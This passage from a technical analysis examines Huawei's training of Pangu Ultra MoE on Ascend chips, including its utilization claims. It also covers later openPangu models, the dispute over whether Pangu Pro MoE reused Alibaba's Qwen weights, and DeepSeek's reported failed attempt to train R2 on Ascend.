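In the standard method, called all-to-all, each chip sends a token directly to every chip that holds one of the token's experts, so about six copies of each token cross the slow network.

The Pangu team's hierarchical version has two steps. Each chip first exchanges tokens with the chips in the same position in the other three servers, so that every server has a full set. Each token crosses the slow network three times in this step, regardless of how many experts it is routed to. Each server then sends the tokens routed to its own experts to the chips that hold those experts, using its fast internal links.

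By the team's count, this cuts transfers between servers from eight per token to three. Two of the experts are typically in the token's own server, so the cut is from six to three. The team also states that total communication falls, but by its own figures it rises from eight transfers per token to eleven. The method works because most of those transfers now use links that are roughly ten times faster.

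With three crossings and the batch settings that the paper's figures imply, each chip receives about 47 MB per exchange, which takes nearly 2 milliseconds at the network's full speed. Each layer needs four exchanges per microbatch, which take about 7.5 of the 60 milliseconds the layer spends on it. If the chips waited for each exchange to finish, they would be idle an eighth of the time.

The team addresses this with adaptive pipe overlap, which runs the forward pass of one microbatch alongside the backward pass of another. The two passes don't depend on each other, so a chip can compute for one while data for the other is in transit. The slow exchanges between servers run during attention and the main expert calculations. The shorter exchanges within a server run while the router assigns tokens to experts and while the shared expert computes. The two kinds of exchange use different links,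 so they can also run at the same time.

The team also reorders the backward pass. An expert layer computes gradients for its inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward pass, and gradients for its parameters, which are not needed until the end of the step. The team postpones the parameter gradients and computes them when a chip would otherwise be waiting for data.

DualPipe, which DeepSeek used for V3, also overlaps forward and backward passes, but the Pangu team rejected it because it doubles the memory needed for parameters. The team instead built on the interleaved pipeline from Pangu Ultra, with two slices per chip. China Telecom also adopted interleaved scheduling for its Ascend-trained models, according to Liu (2025).

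Adaptive pipe overlap hid 95% of the communication, by the team's measurement. That figure covers the tensor, expert and pipeline traffic together.

### Memory, idle processors and overloaded experts

To save memory, the team recomputes some data instead of storing it, but only where this takes little computation. The chip recomputes the sorted copies of tokens, which take up the most space, and the activation function between an expert's two matrix multiplications. It also recomputes the keys and values used in attention, which the model stores in compressed form and the chip expands again for the backward pass. Where recomputing would take a lot of computation, the chip copies the data to the host server's memory and fetches it back shortly before use.

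Some of the delay came from the host processors, which launch work on the chips. In an MoE layer, the host needs the number of tokens going to each expert before it can launch the exchange, and the chip may run out of work in the meantime. Host-related stalls occur at random on different servers, so in a cluster of thousands of chips one server is nearly always holding up the rest. The team reordered the launches so that a long expert calculation is already running while the host gets the token counts. It also tied processes to particular processor cores and removed operations that forced chips and hosts to wait for each other.

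Two methods keep the experts evenly loaded. The first is a penalty added to the training loss,

α × Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, scaled so that an even split gives 1, and *p*ᵢ is the average score that the router gives that expert. The sum is about 1 when the load is even and grows as the router favours a few experts.

The effect depends on which tokens are counted. If each sequence has to use all experts evenly, the experts can't specialize and the training loss is higher. If the count covers all the chips that hold copies of an expert, the model learns best, but the chips have to exchange more data. The team compromises by counting over each group of chips that share a set of experts. In its 20-billion-parameter test, the model learned almost as well this way when α was small.

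The other method moves experts between chips. A planner forecasts each expert's load from a moving average of recent steps and looks for a more even arrangement. Before the next forward pass, the chips swap the affected experts, along with their optimizer data. They swap only in layers where the imbalance has grown, because swapping uses the network. The team reports that this removes 80% to 90% of the imbalance between chips and raises MFU by a tenth.

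When each expert had room for 1.5 times the average load, overloaded experts discarded about 6% of tokens in the 20-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 718-billion-parameter one. Discarding tokens would have been simpler, but it raised the smaller model's training loss by about 0.017.

### Where the gains came from

The team reports the cumulative gain in MFU as it added each group of changes. The last two columns below are calculated from those gains and the starting MFU of 18.9%.

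| Change | Cumulative gain | MFU | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 18.9% | |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% | 15.8% |
| Adaptive pipe overlap | 28.6% | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Host optimization | 49.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% |
| Fused operations | 58.7% | 30.0% | 6.4% |

Hiding the network traffic was the most elaborate of these changes, but it helped less than fixing the stalls on the host processors. That is encouraging for other users of the 910B, because host stalls are a software problem. The result also fits the complaints about immature software that Blablová and Rahman collected.

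The table's heading refers to 6,000 chips, but the 18.9% was measured on about 4,000. The table also omits the gain of a tenth from moving experts. The four listed changes account for the whole rise to 30.0%, so the team must have included expert placement in the baseline or measured it separately.

Pipeline idle time, or the bubble, accounts for only a minor part of the remaining inefficiency. With two slices per chip, the bubble is 10.49%, down from 18.98%. Outside the bubble, the chips still run at only about a third of the team's assumed peak, even though 95% of the communication no longer delays them. The paper doesn't explain why. Likely causes are recomputation, the modest size of each expert's matrices, and element-by-element operations that the matrix units can't do.

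### What the 30% is a percentage of

Unlike the Pangu Ultra paper, this one gives the cluster's speed in tokens per second, which makes it possible to test the MFU. Counting six operations per active parameter, the useful arithmetic is

6 × (39 × 10⁹) × (1.46 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second,

or about 57 TFLOPS for each of 6,000 chips. If that is 30% of the peak, the peak is about 190 TFLOPS. Published figures for the 910B start at 280, and even the 256 that Huawei used in *Pangu Pro MoE* is a good deal higher.

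The reported speed is unlikely to be a misprint, because the baseline run implies almost the same peak, about 190 TFLOPS, from 0.61 million tokens per second on 4,000 chips at an MFU of 18.9%. The team must therefore be counting more arithmetic per token, using an unusually low peak, or both.

Attention is the likely source of the missing arithmetic. The amount of computation it needs depends on the sequence length. The paper doesn't state that length for the main run, but its other figures determine it.

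Each copy of the model uses 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and four copies share each set of experts, so the number of chips must be a multiple of 512. The multiple nearest to 6,000 is 6,144, or 48 copies. With 16 pipeline stages, the reported bubbles of 18.98% and 10.49% both match 64 microbatches per copy. The chosen layout has two sequences per microbatch, so a step processes 48 × 64 × 2 = 6,144 sequences. The cluster processes 25.1 million tokens in each 17.20-second step, or 4,087 tokens per sequence, which is almost certainly 4,096 before rounding.

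The paper gives the number of attention heads, 128, but not their size. If Pangu Ultra MoE uses the same sizes as DeepSeek-V3, 192 for queries and keys and 128 for values, then attention adds

6 × 61 × 128 × (192 + 128) × 4,096 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

when every pair of tokens counts. This is 26% on top of the 2.34 × 10¹¹ for the parameters. It is also 2.7 times what the usual formula based on layer width would give, because the heads in this kind of attention are together much wider than the layer.

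The table shows what each way of counting implies for a cluster of 6,144 chips. The 313 and 376 in the last columns are the peaks of a 910B with 20 and 24 cores.

| Arithmetic counted | TFLOPS per chip | Peak implied by 30% | MFU at a peak of 256 | at 313 | at 376 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 56 | 185 | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| With attention to earlier tokens only | 63 | 210 | 25% | 20% | 17% |
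| With the full attention matrix | 70 | 234 | 27% | 22% | 19% |

Counting attention closes much of the gap. The extra prediction layer adds perhaps 4% more arithmetic, which brings the implied peak to about 245 TFLOPS. That is within 5% of 256, so the simplest explanation is that the team used 256 here too and counted the arithmetic generously.

Alternatively, sequences of 8,192 tokens with the full attention matrix would imply a peak of about 280 TFLOPS, which matches CSET's figure for the slowest 910B. The team used sequences of that length in its 128-chip test. In the main run, however, the step time and throughput would then require microbatches of one sequence, and the paper gives two.

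The 30% figure overstates utilization. Against a peak of either 313 or 376 TFLOPS, utilization is between 15% and 22%, depending on how one counts attention. Throughput, at about 238 tokens per second per chip, is a more useful measure because it doesn't depend on the choice of peak, and another lab could compare it directly with its own speed on a model of similar size.

### From 30% to 41%, and how long the run took

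At the end of May 2025, Huawei published a second technical report on the same model. 赵 (2025), in *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*, relays Huawei's claim that another month of work raised MFU from 30% to 41% on a cluster of ten thousand chips. Huawei attributed the gain to better overlap of communication, less waiting for the hosts, adaptive memory management, faster operations, and rearranging the data so that each copy of the model does an equal amount of attention work.

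If the team counted the same way, 41% corresponds to about 325 tokens per second per chip and a real MFU of 20% to 31%. A gain of more than a third in a month is large but believable, because the first paper already listed finer overlap and new fused operations as work in progress.

The same announcement gives the amount of training data as "over 18TB". This probably means 18 trillion tokens, since 18 terabytes of text would be only a few trillion, very little for a model of this size. On that assumption, the training compute was

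6 × (39 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about 40% of what Pangu Ultra took. The larger model was the smaller run.

The dates are harder to reconcile with the reported speed. At 1.46 million tokens per second, training on 18 trillion tokens takes 143 days without interruption, and at the baseline speed it takes 342. The first paper appeared in early May and already contained benchmark scores for a post-trained version of the model. So pre-training began before mid-December 2024, ran on more chips than the paper describes, or had covered only part of the data when that version was tested. The first paper doesn't give start and end dates or a count of hardware failures, which would have cleared this up.

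The announcement attributes the stability of the long run to depth-scaled sandwich norm and TinyInit, the two techniques from Pangu Ultra. It also reports that Huawei ran the reinforcement learning on CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, which are newer hardware than the 910B cluster for which the team reported 30% utilization.

### Benchmarks against DeepSeek-R1

Pangu Ultra MoE is a fairer match for DeepSeek-R1 than Pangu Ultra was, because the two models use almost the same number of parameters per token. On the 12 general and reasoning benchmarks in the paper, the Pangu model is ahead on seven, behind on three and level on two. These are some of the scores:

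| Benchmark | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| C-SimpleQA (short factual questions in Chinese) | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Most of these differences are too small to matter. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so even the lead of nearly four points is only seven or eight questions, little more than one standard error. The lead over R1 on C-SimpleQA is real, but Pangu Ultra MoE scored lower there than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3-0324, which got 72.4 in the Pangu team's own test.

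The team measured only one of R1's 12 scores itself, on the programming benchmark MBPP+, where the two models tie. The others evidently come from elsewhere, as they did in the Pangu Ultra paper. That matters less here because the large distortions in the earlier comparison came from multiple-choice tests of models without post-training, and none of the margins in this table is suspiciously wide.

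The team also claims an advantage in medicine, based on scores of 87.1 against 85.8 on MedQA and 80.8 against 78.6 on MedMCQA. Narrow leads on two sets of exam questions are weak evidence for that claim.

Overall, by Huawei's own tests, the model looks about as good as R1, four months after R1's release.

### The open release and later Pangu models

Huawei first sold the model commercially. 环球网's *华为云盘古大模型5.5发布,五大基础模型全面升级* (2025) reports that Huawei launched it in June 2025 as part of Pangu 5.5 and presented it as proof that world-class models can be trained on Ascend.

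Huawei released the parameters of an updated version, openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1, on 15 October 2025. The model runs on 32 Ascend chips with 64 GB each, and there is an 8-bit version for smaller installations, according to *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (昇腾社区, 2025) on Huawei's developer site. GitCode's *openharmony-models* page lists better tool use and fewer invented facts as the main improvements over version 1.0. These look like results of further post-training, so they add nothing to the evidence on pre-training.

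The October announcement is an installation guide for the model and gives no token count, licence terms or independent test results. The figure of 18 trillion tokens and the comparison with R1 therefore rest on Huawei's statements from May.

Huawei has since disclosed more about its training data. The model card for *openPangu-R-72B-2512* describes an MoE model trained on Ascend. The model has 74 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 24 trillion tokens. The card also describes a change to the attention mechanism that cut the largest internal values from the thousands to the hundreds. Very large values are a common source of numerical problems, especially at low precision.

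openPangu-2.0 came out in stages during 2026. The smaller Flash model, with 92 billion parameters and 6 billion active, appeared on 30 June, and the 505-billion-parameter Pro model on 31 July. Pro has 18 billion active parameters, and Huawei trained it on about 34 trillion tokens, as the technology site 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) reports. The 6*ND* rule allows a comparison with the earlier runs:

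| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 39 billion | about 18 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 | 15 billion | 24 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 18 billion | about 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Each of the later models in the table used less than half as much compute as the dense model of April 2025, so they are not evidence that Ascend clusters can handle larger runs than they did in early 2025. The later models may still be as good as the dense one, since a good MoE model learns more from each operation.

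A shortage of chips is at least part of the reason. IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026) reports that Yu Chengdong, a Huawei executive director, explained openPangu-2.0-Pro's modest size by saying that Huawei had given much of its computing power to other Chinese companies and kept little for itself. He also cited the high cost of compute and a focus on how fast the model runs. Huawei sells the chips, so Yu has an interest in describing demand as strong, but his explanation fits the table.

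Huawei claims that training openPangu-2.0 on Ascend was 30% more efficient, but the baseline is unclear. AI-Radar's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0* attributes the gain to optimization for supernodes and adds that throughput on sequences of 512,000 tokens rose by 50%. But Huawei says it pre-trained the Pro model entirely on the 910B, and its CloudMatrix supernode uses the 910C. Perhaps the 30% comes from a different system, or one of the two accounts describes the hardware imprecisely. Either way, the gain can't be converted into an MFU without a baseline.

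Independent evidence on the quality of openPangu-2.0-Pro is also scarce. According to 智东西, its technical report compares only Huawei's own two models. 智东西 also judged that the model trails the best ones on complex software engineering. Open Source For You noted in August that no independent benchmark organization had verified the performance claims.

Huawei's most useful step for outsiders was releasing the code for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on 28 September 2026 (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). According to 李's *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (2026), the training framework covers pre-training from scratch on large clusters and has features that keep jobs running through faults. A customer with a few hundred Ascend chips can now measure tokens per second with Huawei's code and compare the result with Huawei's claims.

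Huawei's cloud service added a newer version, openPangu-2.1-Pro, on 16 November. 钛媒体's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro上线华为云* lists improvements in agents, coding and inference, including the ability to write operations for Ascend chips, but doesn't cover how Huawei trained the model.

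## The dispute over whether Pangu models were trained from scratch

A Pangu model's benchmark scores are evidence about Ascend chips only if Huawei trained the model from scratch on those chips. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built one Pangu model from the parameters of a model by the Chinese internet company Alibaba.

The disputed model was Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei released openly on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It has 72 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Pangu Pro MoE* reports that the model was pre-trained on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 NPUs. The first 9.6 trillion tokens were general text, the next 3 trillion leaned towards science, code and reasoning, and the last 0.4 trillion were the highest-quality data. By the 6*ND* rule, the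 run took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of Pangu Ultra's total. At the speed per chip that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, it would take about two months without interruption.

The model's main novelty is how it chooses experts. Each layer has 64 experts, split into eight groups, usually with one group per chip, and each token goes to the best-scoring expert in every group. This gives every chip the same amount of work, which ordinary routing can't guarantee.

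The rest of the design matters more to the dispute. Pangu Pro MoE has 48 layers, a width of 5,120 and 40 attention heads, the same as Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model Alibaba released in September 2024. The Pangu team says it chose these dimensions by simulating inference speed on Ascend servers. The match is weak evidence that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen, since other models of this size have similar dimensions.

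### The HonestAGI analysis

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which HonestAGI posted on GitHub on 4 July, argues that Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling turns a trained dense model into an MoE model, typically by keeping the attention matrices, making experts out of the feed-forward blocks, and training further.

Yoon and colleagues compare the attention blocks of different models. The block in each layer has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. In Pangu Pro MoE, the query matrix alone holds 26 million numbers. Yoon and colleagues reduce each matrix to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries, so a model with 48 layers yields four curves of 48 points each. They then calculate how closely each curve correlates with the same curve from another model, stretching the shorter curve if the models differ in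 depth. The idea is that further training changes the individual entries but mostly preserves the pattern of spread from layer to layer.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar when one model was known to derive from another, including an MoE model that Alibaba had upcycled from its own Qwen-1.8B.

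This is suggestive, but there are good technical objections. Correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9, and separately trained models of different sizes in one family share a training recipe, not weights. A developer who imitated Alibaba's recipe might therefore get close to 0.927 without copying weights. The curves also contain less information than 48 independent measurements, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two smooth curves that both rise with depth will correlate whatever their origin. Judging how surprising 0.927 is would require many independently trained models of the same shape, but Yoon and colleagues had only a dozen, of various shapes.

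*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a later tool that combines these curves with three other signals, gives the method some support. The paper reports no false positives in 107 comparisons of models with bases they did not come from. That result is for all four signals together, so it doesn't show how reliable the curves are alone.

zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the HonestAGI post also pointed to a notice in Huawei's released code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is common and legitimate, but it is not evidence of where the model's parameters came from. zhangxinyue adds that the post's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, though the author's identity hardly matters because anyone could download both models and repeat the calculation.

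### Huawei's denial

Noah's Ark Lab, the Huawei research division behind Pangu, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that the lab had "made key innovations in architecture design and technical features", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab described the model as trained from scratch on Ascend hardware. The lab also addressed the copyright notice, saying it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, Yicai Global reports.

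The Star also reports that the lab called Pangu Pro MoE the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend chips. That can't be literally true, since Huawei had already described Pangu Ultra in April. The lab may have meant the first of its type.

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under a permissive licence, so Huawei could have built on it openly by giving credit. The dispute is over whether Huawei trained its Pangu model from scratch, as it claimed. Huawei could settle this by releasing copies of the model saved at the start of training, because a model that starts from random weights does not resemble Qwen in its first few thousand steps.

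### The anonymous insider's account

A day after the denial, a long Chinese text was circulating under the title *盘古之殇* ("The sorrow of Pangu"). Its anonymous writer claims to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab. The writer accuses a separate group in the lab, the small-model laboratory, of repeatedly taking other companies' models and presenting them as its own work. The account covers these models:

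| Model | What the writer alleges |
|---|---|
| 135B V2, an earlier dense model | Continued training of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, with added layers and wider feed-forward blocks |
| Pangu Pro MoE, 72B | Continued training of Qwen2.5-14B |
| One 718B MoE model | Continued training of DeepSeek-V3, with the loaded parameters frozen |
| 135B V3, published as Pangu Ultra | Honest training from scratch |
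| Another 718B MoE model | Honest training from scratch, with many problems |

According to the writer, the old 135B model had 107 layers and its supposed successor only 82, and the successor's code still used Qwen's name. The group had told colleagues that it built Pangu Pro MoE by expanding its own 7-billion-parameter model. Even if true, that account would contradict the published report. The writer also heard from colleagues that the group deliberately trained on dirty data to remove traces of Qwen.

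The writer offers no documents, citing a fear of being identified, and admits that part of the account is second-hand. The writer also has an obvious partisan interest as a member of the team that made Pangu Ultra, and the account praises that team and attacks a rival one.

But the account is more believable about Ascend, where it partly helps Huawei. The writer confirms that Huawei trains its large models mainly on its own chips, and describes how the chips went from being full of bugs to being able to train a model. The small-model laboratory had a good number of Nvidia cards and trained on them before moving to Ascend. The writer doesn't explain which chips the laboratory used for each model.

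### A stronger test of Pangu Pro MoE

In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University published a much more demanding test. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) looks for a correspondence between the parameters themselves instead of summarizing each matrix in one number.

The test starts with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters a model. In both Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, each list has 5,120 numbers. There is no reason to expect two independently trained models to use the same position in the list for the same purpose. Using the 101,486 tokens that the two vocabularies share, Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. For unrelated models, this rotation mixes all the positions together. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, it was close to a permutation, in which each position in one model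 corresponds to a single position in the other.

Zhang scores the match by adding up the rotation's entries at the matched positions. A perfect match would score 5,120, and this pair scored 3,862. The probability of a score of at least *c* arising by chance is at most roughly

*n*! × exp(−*c*²/2),

where *n* is the width of the model and *n*! counts the possible ways of matching the positions. With *n* = 5,120 and *c* = 3,862, it is below 10⁻³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The same formula implies that chance would rarely produce a score above about 280.

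Zhang warns that rounding errors make such extreme probabilities unreliable, and that a bad error could halve the score. Even half of 3,862 is about seven times what chance could explain. Zhang also found matches in the attention matrices and in the shared experts.

To check whether similar training data could explain this, Zhang trained four small models, using two datasets and two sets of random starting values. Models with the same starting values matched even when their data differed, but sharing only the data did not produce a match. The test also showed no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large models from different Chinese companies.

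The positions seem to be in a different order in the two models. Reordering them consistently leaves a model's output unchanged but keeps an entry-by-entry comparison of the matrices from revealing a match. Ordinary training doesn't reorder positions, so the change looks deliberate, and Zhang classifies the case as obfuscation. HonestAGI's method still works because a standard deviation doesn't depend on order.

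The test cannot show which model came first, but Qwen2.5-14B is about nine months older. Pangu Pro MoE very probably contains Alibaba's weights, and Huawei's denial is hard to reconcile with Zhang's result.

The dispute has no agreed resolution. In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir still described an accusation that Huawei denies. They also wrote that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers, which goes too far, since Zhang tested the public parameters within weeks. According to DIGITIMES, the departure of the lab's director in March 2026 revived interest in the affair, but it is not evidence either way.

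### What reuse means for the evidence on Ascend

Whether Huawei reused weights is a separate question from whether its clusters sustained long training. A chip does the same multiplications whether the weights start out random or come from a finished model. MFU depends on the model's shape, the batch size and how engineers divide the work, so reuse alone would not make a measured MFU wrong.

Reuse undermines the argument that a good model implies a sound training run. If Pangu Pro MoE began with Alibaba's weights, much of its ability came from Alibaba's training, and a mediocre run on Ascend might only have needed to preserve it. Starting from a finished model also skips the stage in which a network learns everything from random values. Pangu Pro MoE's scores are therefore weak evidence that Ascend can produce a good model from scratch.

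It may still be evidence of a long run. The anonymous writer claims that the group spent enough computing power on altering Qwen's weights to have trained a model of the same class from scratch. Zhang's results allow a rough check. Working backwards from the published probabilities gives the score for other pairs as a share of the maximum:

| Pair | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | Post-training only | 100% |
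| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Continued pre-training | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE | Disputed | 75% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Continued pre-training | 71% |

By this score, Pangu Pro MoE differs from Qwen2.5-14B about as much as Qwen2.5-7B differs from its predecessor. That is consistent with extensive further training of the Qwen model and would be unusual after only light training. But the Llama models barely changed despite continued pre-training, so the score can't be used to estimate the number of training tokens. It also can't be used to determine which chips the model was trained on.

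The account supports Huawei's main claim about Pangu Ultra. The writer vouches that the model was trained from scratch without loss spikes, but also recalls that the team rolled it back and restarted several times when its gradients looked abnormal, which the paper does not mention. If so, the smooth loss curve was due partly to the model's design and partly to people watching the run and intervening. According to the writer, Huawei had also tried and failed to train a dense model with 230 billion parameters from scratch before its published successes.

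Pangu Ultra MoE is the hardest case, because the writer describes two models with 718 billion parameters and doesn't identify which one Huawei published. According to the writer, work on both began after DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. At the reported speed, pre-training that began then would not have finished before Huawei's first paper in early May. If the writer is right about the start date, Huawei used more chips than it described, tested the model before pre-training was complete, or did not train it from scratch.

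If parameters were frozen, as alleged, the utilization figure could also be too high. A frozen matrix needs no gradients of its own, so it takes four operations per parameter and token instead of six, and the usual formula would overstate the useful arithmetic by up to half. This probably doesn't apply to the reported 30%, because the Pangu team describes in detail how it schedules the parameter gradients, which a run with mostly frozen parameters would hardly need.

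Huawei released the parameters of an updated Pangu Ultra MoE in October 2025, so outsiders can investigate this case further. The model is slightly wider than DeepSeek-V3, but Zhang's method detected links between Llama models of different widths. A similar check on Pangu Ultra would require Huawei to publish that model's parameters.

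## DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025 and the experience of other firms

On 14 August 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. According to insideHPC's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia's processors after it released R1 in January, and the company then met "persistent technical issues" in training. Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but they never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The two companies were still working to make R2 compatible with Ascend for inference, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles*.

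The Reuters, Semafor and SiliconANGLE coverage all goes back to the same three people, the sources for the Financial Times report. Mishra (2025), in *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues*, relayed that report for Reuters, and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) summarized it the same day. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) credits the three sources to Reuters, which makes it look as if Reuters had confirmed the account independently. The insideHPC, TrendForce and SiliconANGLE articles include no statement from DeepSeek or Huawei.

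### What the sources said about R2

The Financial Times also reported complaints that Chinese chips in general are less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links between them and worse software. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* attributes these complaints to industry sources and separates them from DeepSeek's own problems. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei* instead reports that DeepSeek itself ran into unstable performance, slow links and the limits of CANN, and it changes the "technical issues" to "persistent Huawei hardware failures". The passages that insideHPC quotes don't support that, since a technical issue could just as well be a bug in a software library.

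The accounts don't name the chip, which could have been the 910B, with its slow network between servers, or the 910C in supernodes. They also don't give the size of the cluster, how long DeepSeek kept trying, or whether training crashed, ran very slowly or produced a bad model.

The stage of training matters even more, and it isn't publicly known either. DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a model it had already pre-trained. It could have been doing the same with a newer base model for R2, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about pre-training. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside knew whether DeepSeek had finished pre-training R2.

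DeepSeek had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. In May 2025, Huawei reported a training speed of 1.46 million tokens per second for a model of about the same size. At that speed, processing V3's training data would take 117 days without interruption. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and had planned to launch R2 in May. A run that started the day after R1's release would have ended in the middle of May, leaving no time for porting the code or for post-training. Either DeepSeek had many more Ascend chips than the 6,000 or so in Huawei's cluster, or it was not attempting a full pre-training run of that length, or the May date became unrealistic as soon as it agreed to switch to Ascend.

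SiliconANGLE reports that the official pressure on DeepSeek to use Ascend came after the United States stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, which would have left too little time to train a model on Ascend for a May launch. SiliconANGLE is probably mistaken, since insideHPC and TrendForce both date the pressure from R1's release.

It is also unclear how much Ascend contributed to the delay. One person told the Financial Times that the chip trouble was the main reason R2 missed its May date, and *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) repeats this without mentioning that it came from a single source. TrendForce collects other explanations from Reuters, which reported in June that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance, and from the Chinese site Mydrivers, which cited industry sources who blamed poor domestic training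 data and a severe shortage of high-end GPUs.

The shortage is consistent with the Financial Times account, since it would have made Ascend more attractive to try and slowed the return to Nvidia. The claim about data is less credible, because Mydrivers' sources contrast R2 with an R1 supposedly built on OpenAI's "certified" training data, and TrendForce gives no evidence that R1 was built that way. Outsiders can't tell whether Liang's dissatisfaction was a separate cause or a consequence of the failed training.

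DeepSeek came closest to commenting publicly a week later. *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) describes the release of V3.1, a model optimized for Chinese chips. DeepSeek said it had used UE8M0 FP8, an 8-bit floating-point (FP8) format designed for domestic chips that were soon to appear. The Decoder notes that the 910C has no native FP8 support, so the format was meant for later hardware. V3.1 also continued from an existing V3 checkpoint, so it is not evidence of pre-training on Ascend. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an unnamed American official said that DeepSeek had again used Nvidia chips to train V4, its next major model.

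### How unstable chips, slow links and weak software affect a run

The three general complaints have different consequences, and some of them may not explain a run that never succeeds.

An unstable chip can stop the whole cluster, because no chip can start the next step until all have finished the current one. When one fails, thousands of others wait until the software times out, restarts the job from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. A chip that only slows down can also waste a lot of time, because it delays every step and nothing triggers a repair.

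The cost of these stops grows faster than the number of faults. Suppose the cluster fails at random every *M* hours on average, takes *R* hours to restart, and saves its progress after every *τ* hours of work. Ignoring the time taken by saving and any faults during a restart, each saved block of work takes on average

(*M* + *R*) × (*e*^(*τ*/*M*) − 1) hours.

At the failure rate per chip of Reflection's Nvidia cluster, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop every 3.1 hours. With hourly saves and half-hour restarts, an hour of useful work would take about 1.4 hours. If the chips failed five times as often, the cluster would stop every 38 minutes and the same work would take 4.4 hours. Saving every ten minutes would reduce this to about 2.1 hours. Unreliable chips can therefore make a run impractical, though not impossible, and good recovery software can save much of the lost time. The fivefold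 figure is an illustration, as nobody has published failure rates for DeepSeek's Ascend cluster.

Slow links have a milder effect because they make the run slower and more expensive but don't change the resulting model. Suppose a step needs 10 seconds of computing and 4 seconds of data exchange. It takes 14 seconds if the chips do one after the other, and 10 if they do both at once. With links a third as fast, the exchange takes 12 seconds, so the step takes 22 seconds if the chips do one after the other, and 12 if they do both at once.

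DeepSeek had trained V3 using its DualPipe schedule and doing much of the arithmetic in FP8, which halves the data to move compared with 16-bit numbers. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that trains on Ascend, told investors in April 2025 that the 910B supported neither DualPipe nor FP8 training, according to its record of the meeting. If DeepSeek used that chip, it had to do without two of the methods that had made V3 cheap to train. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek had tuned its platform specifically for Nvidia hardware.

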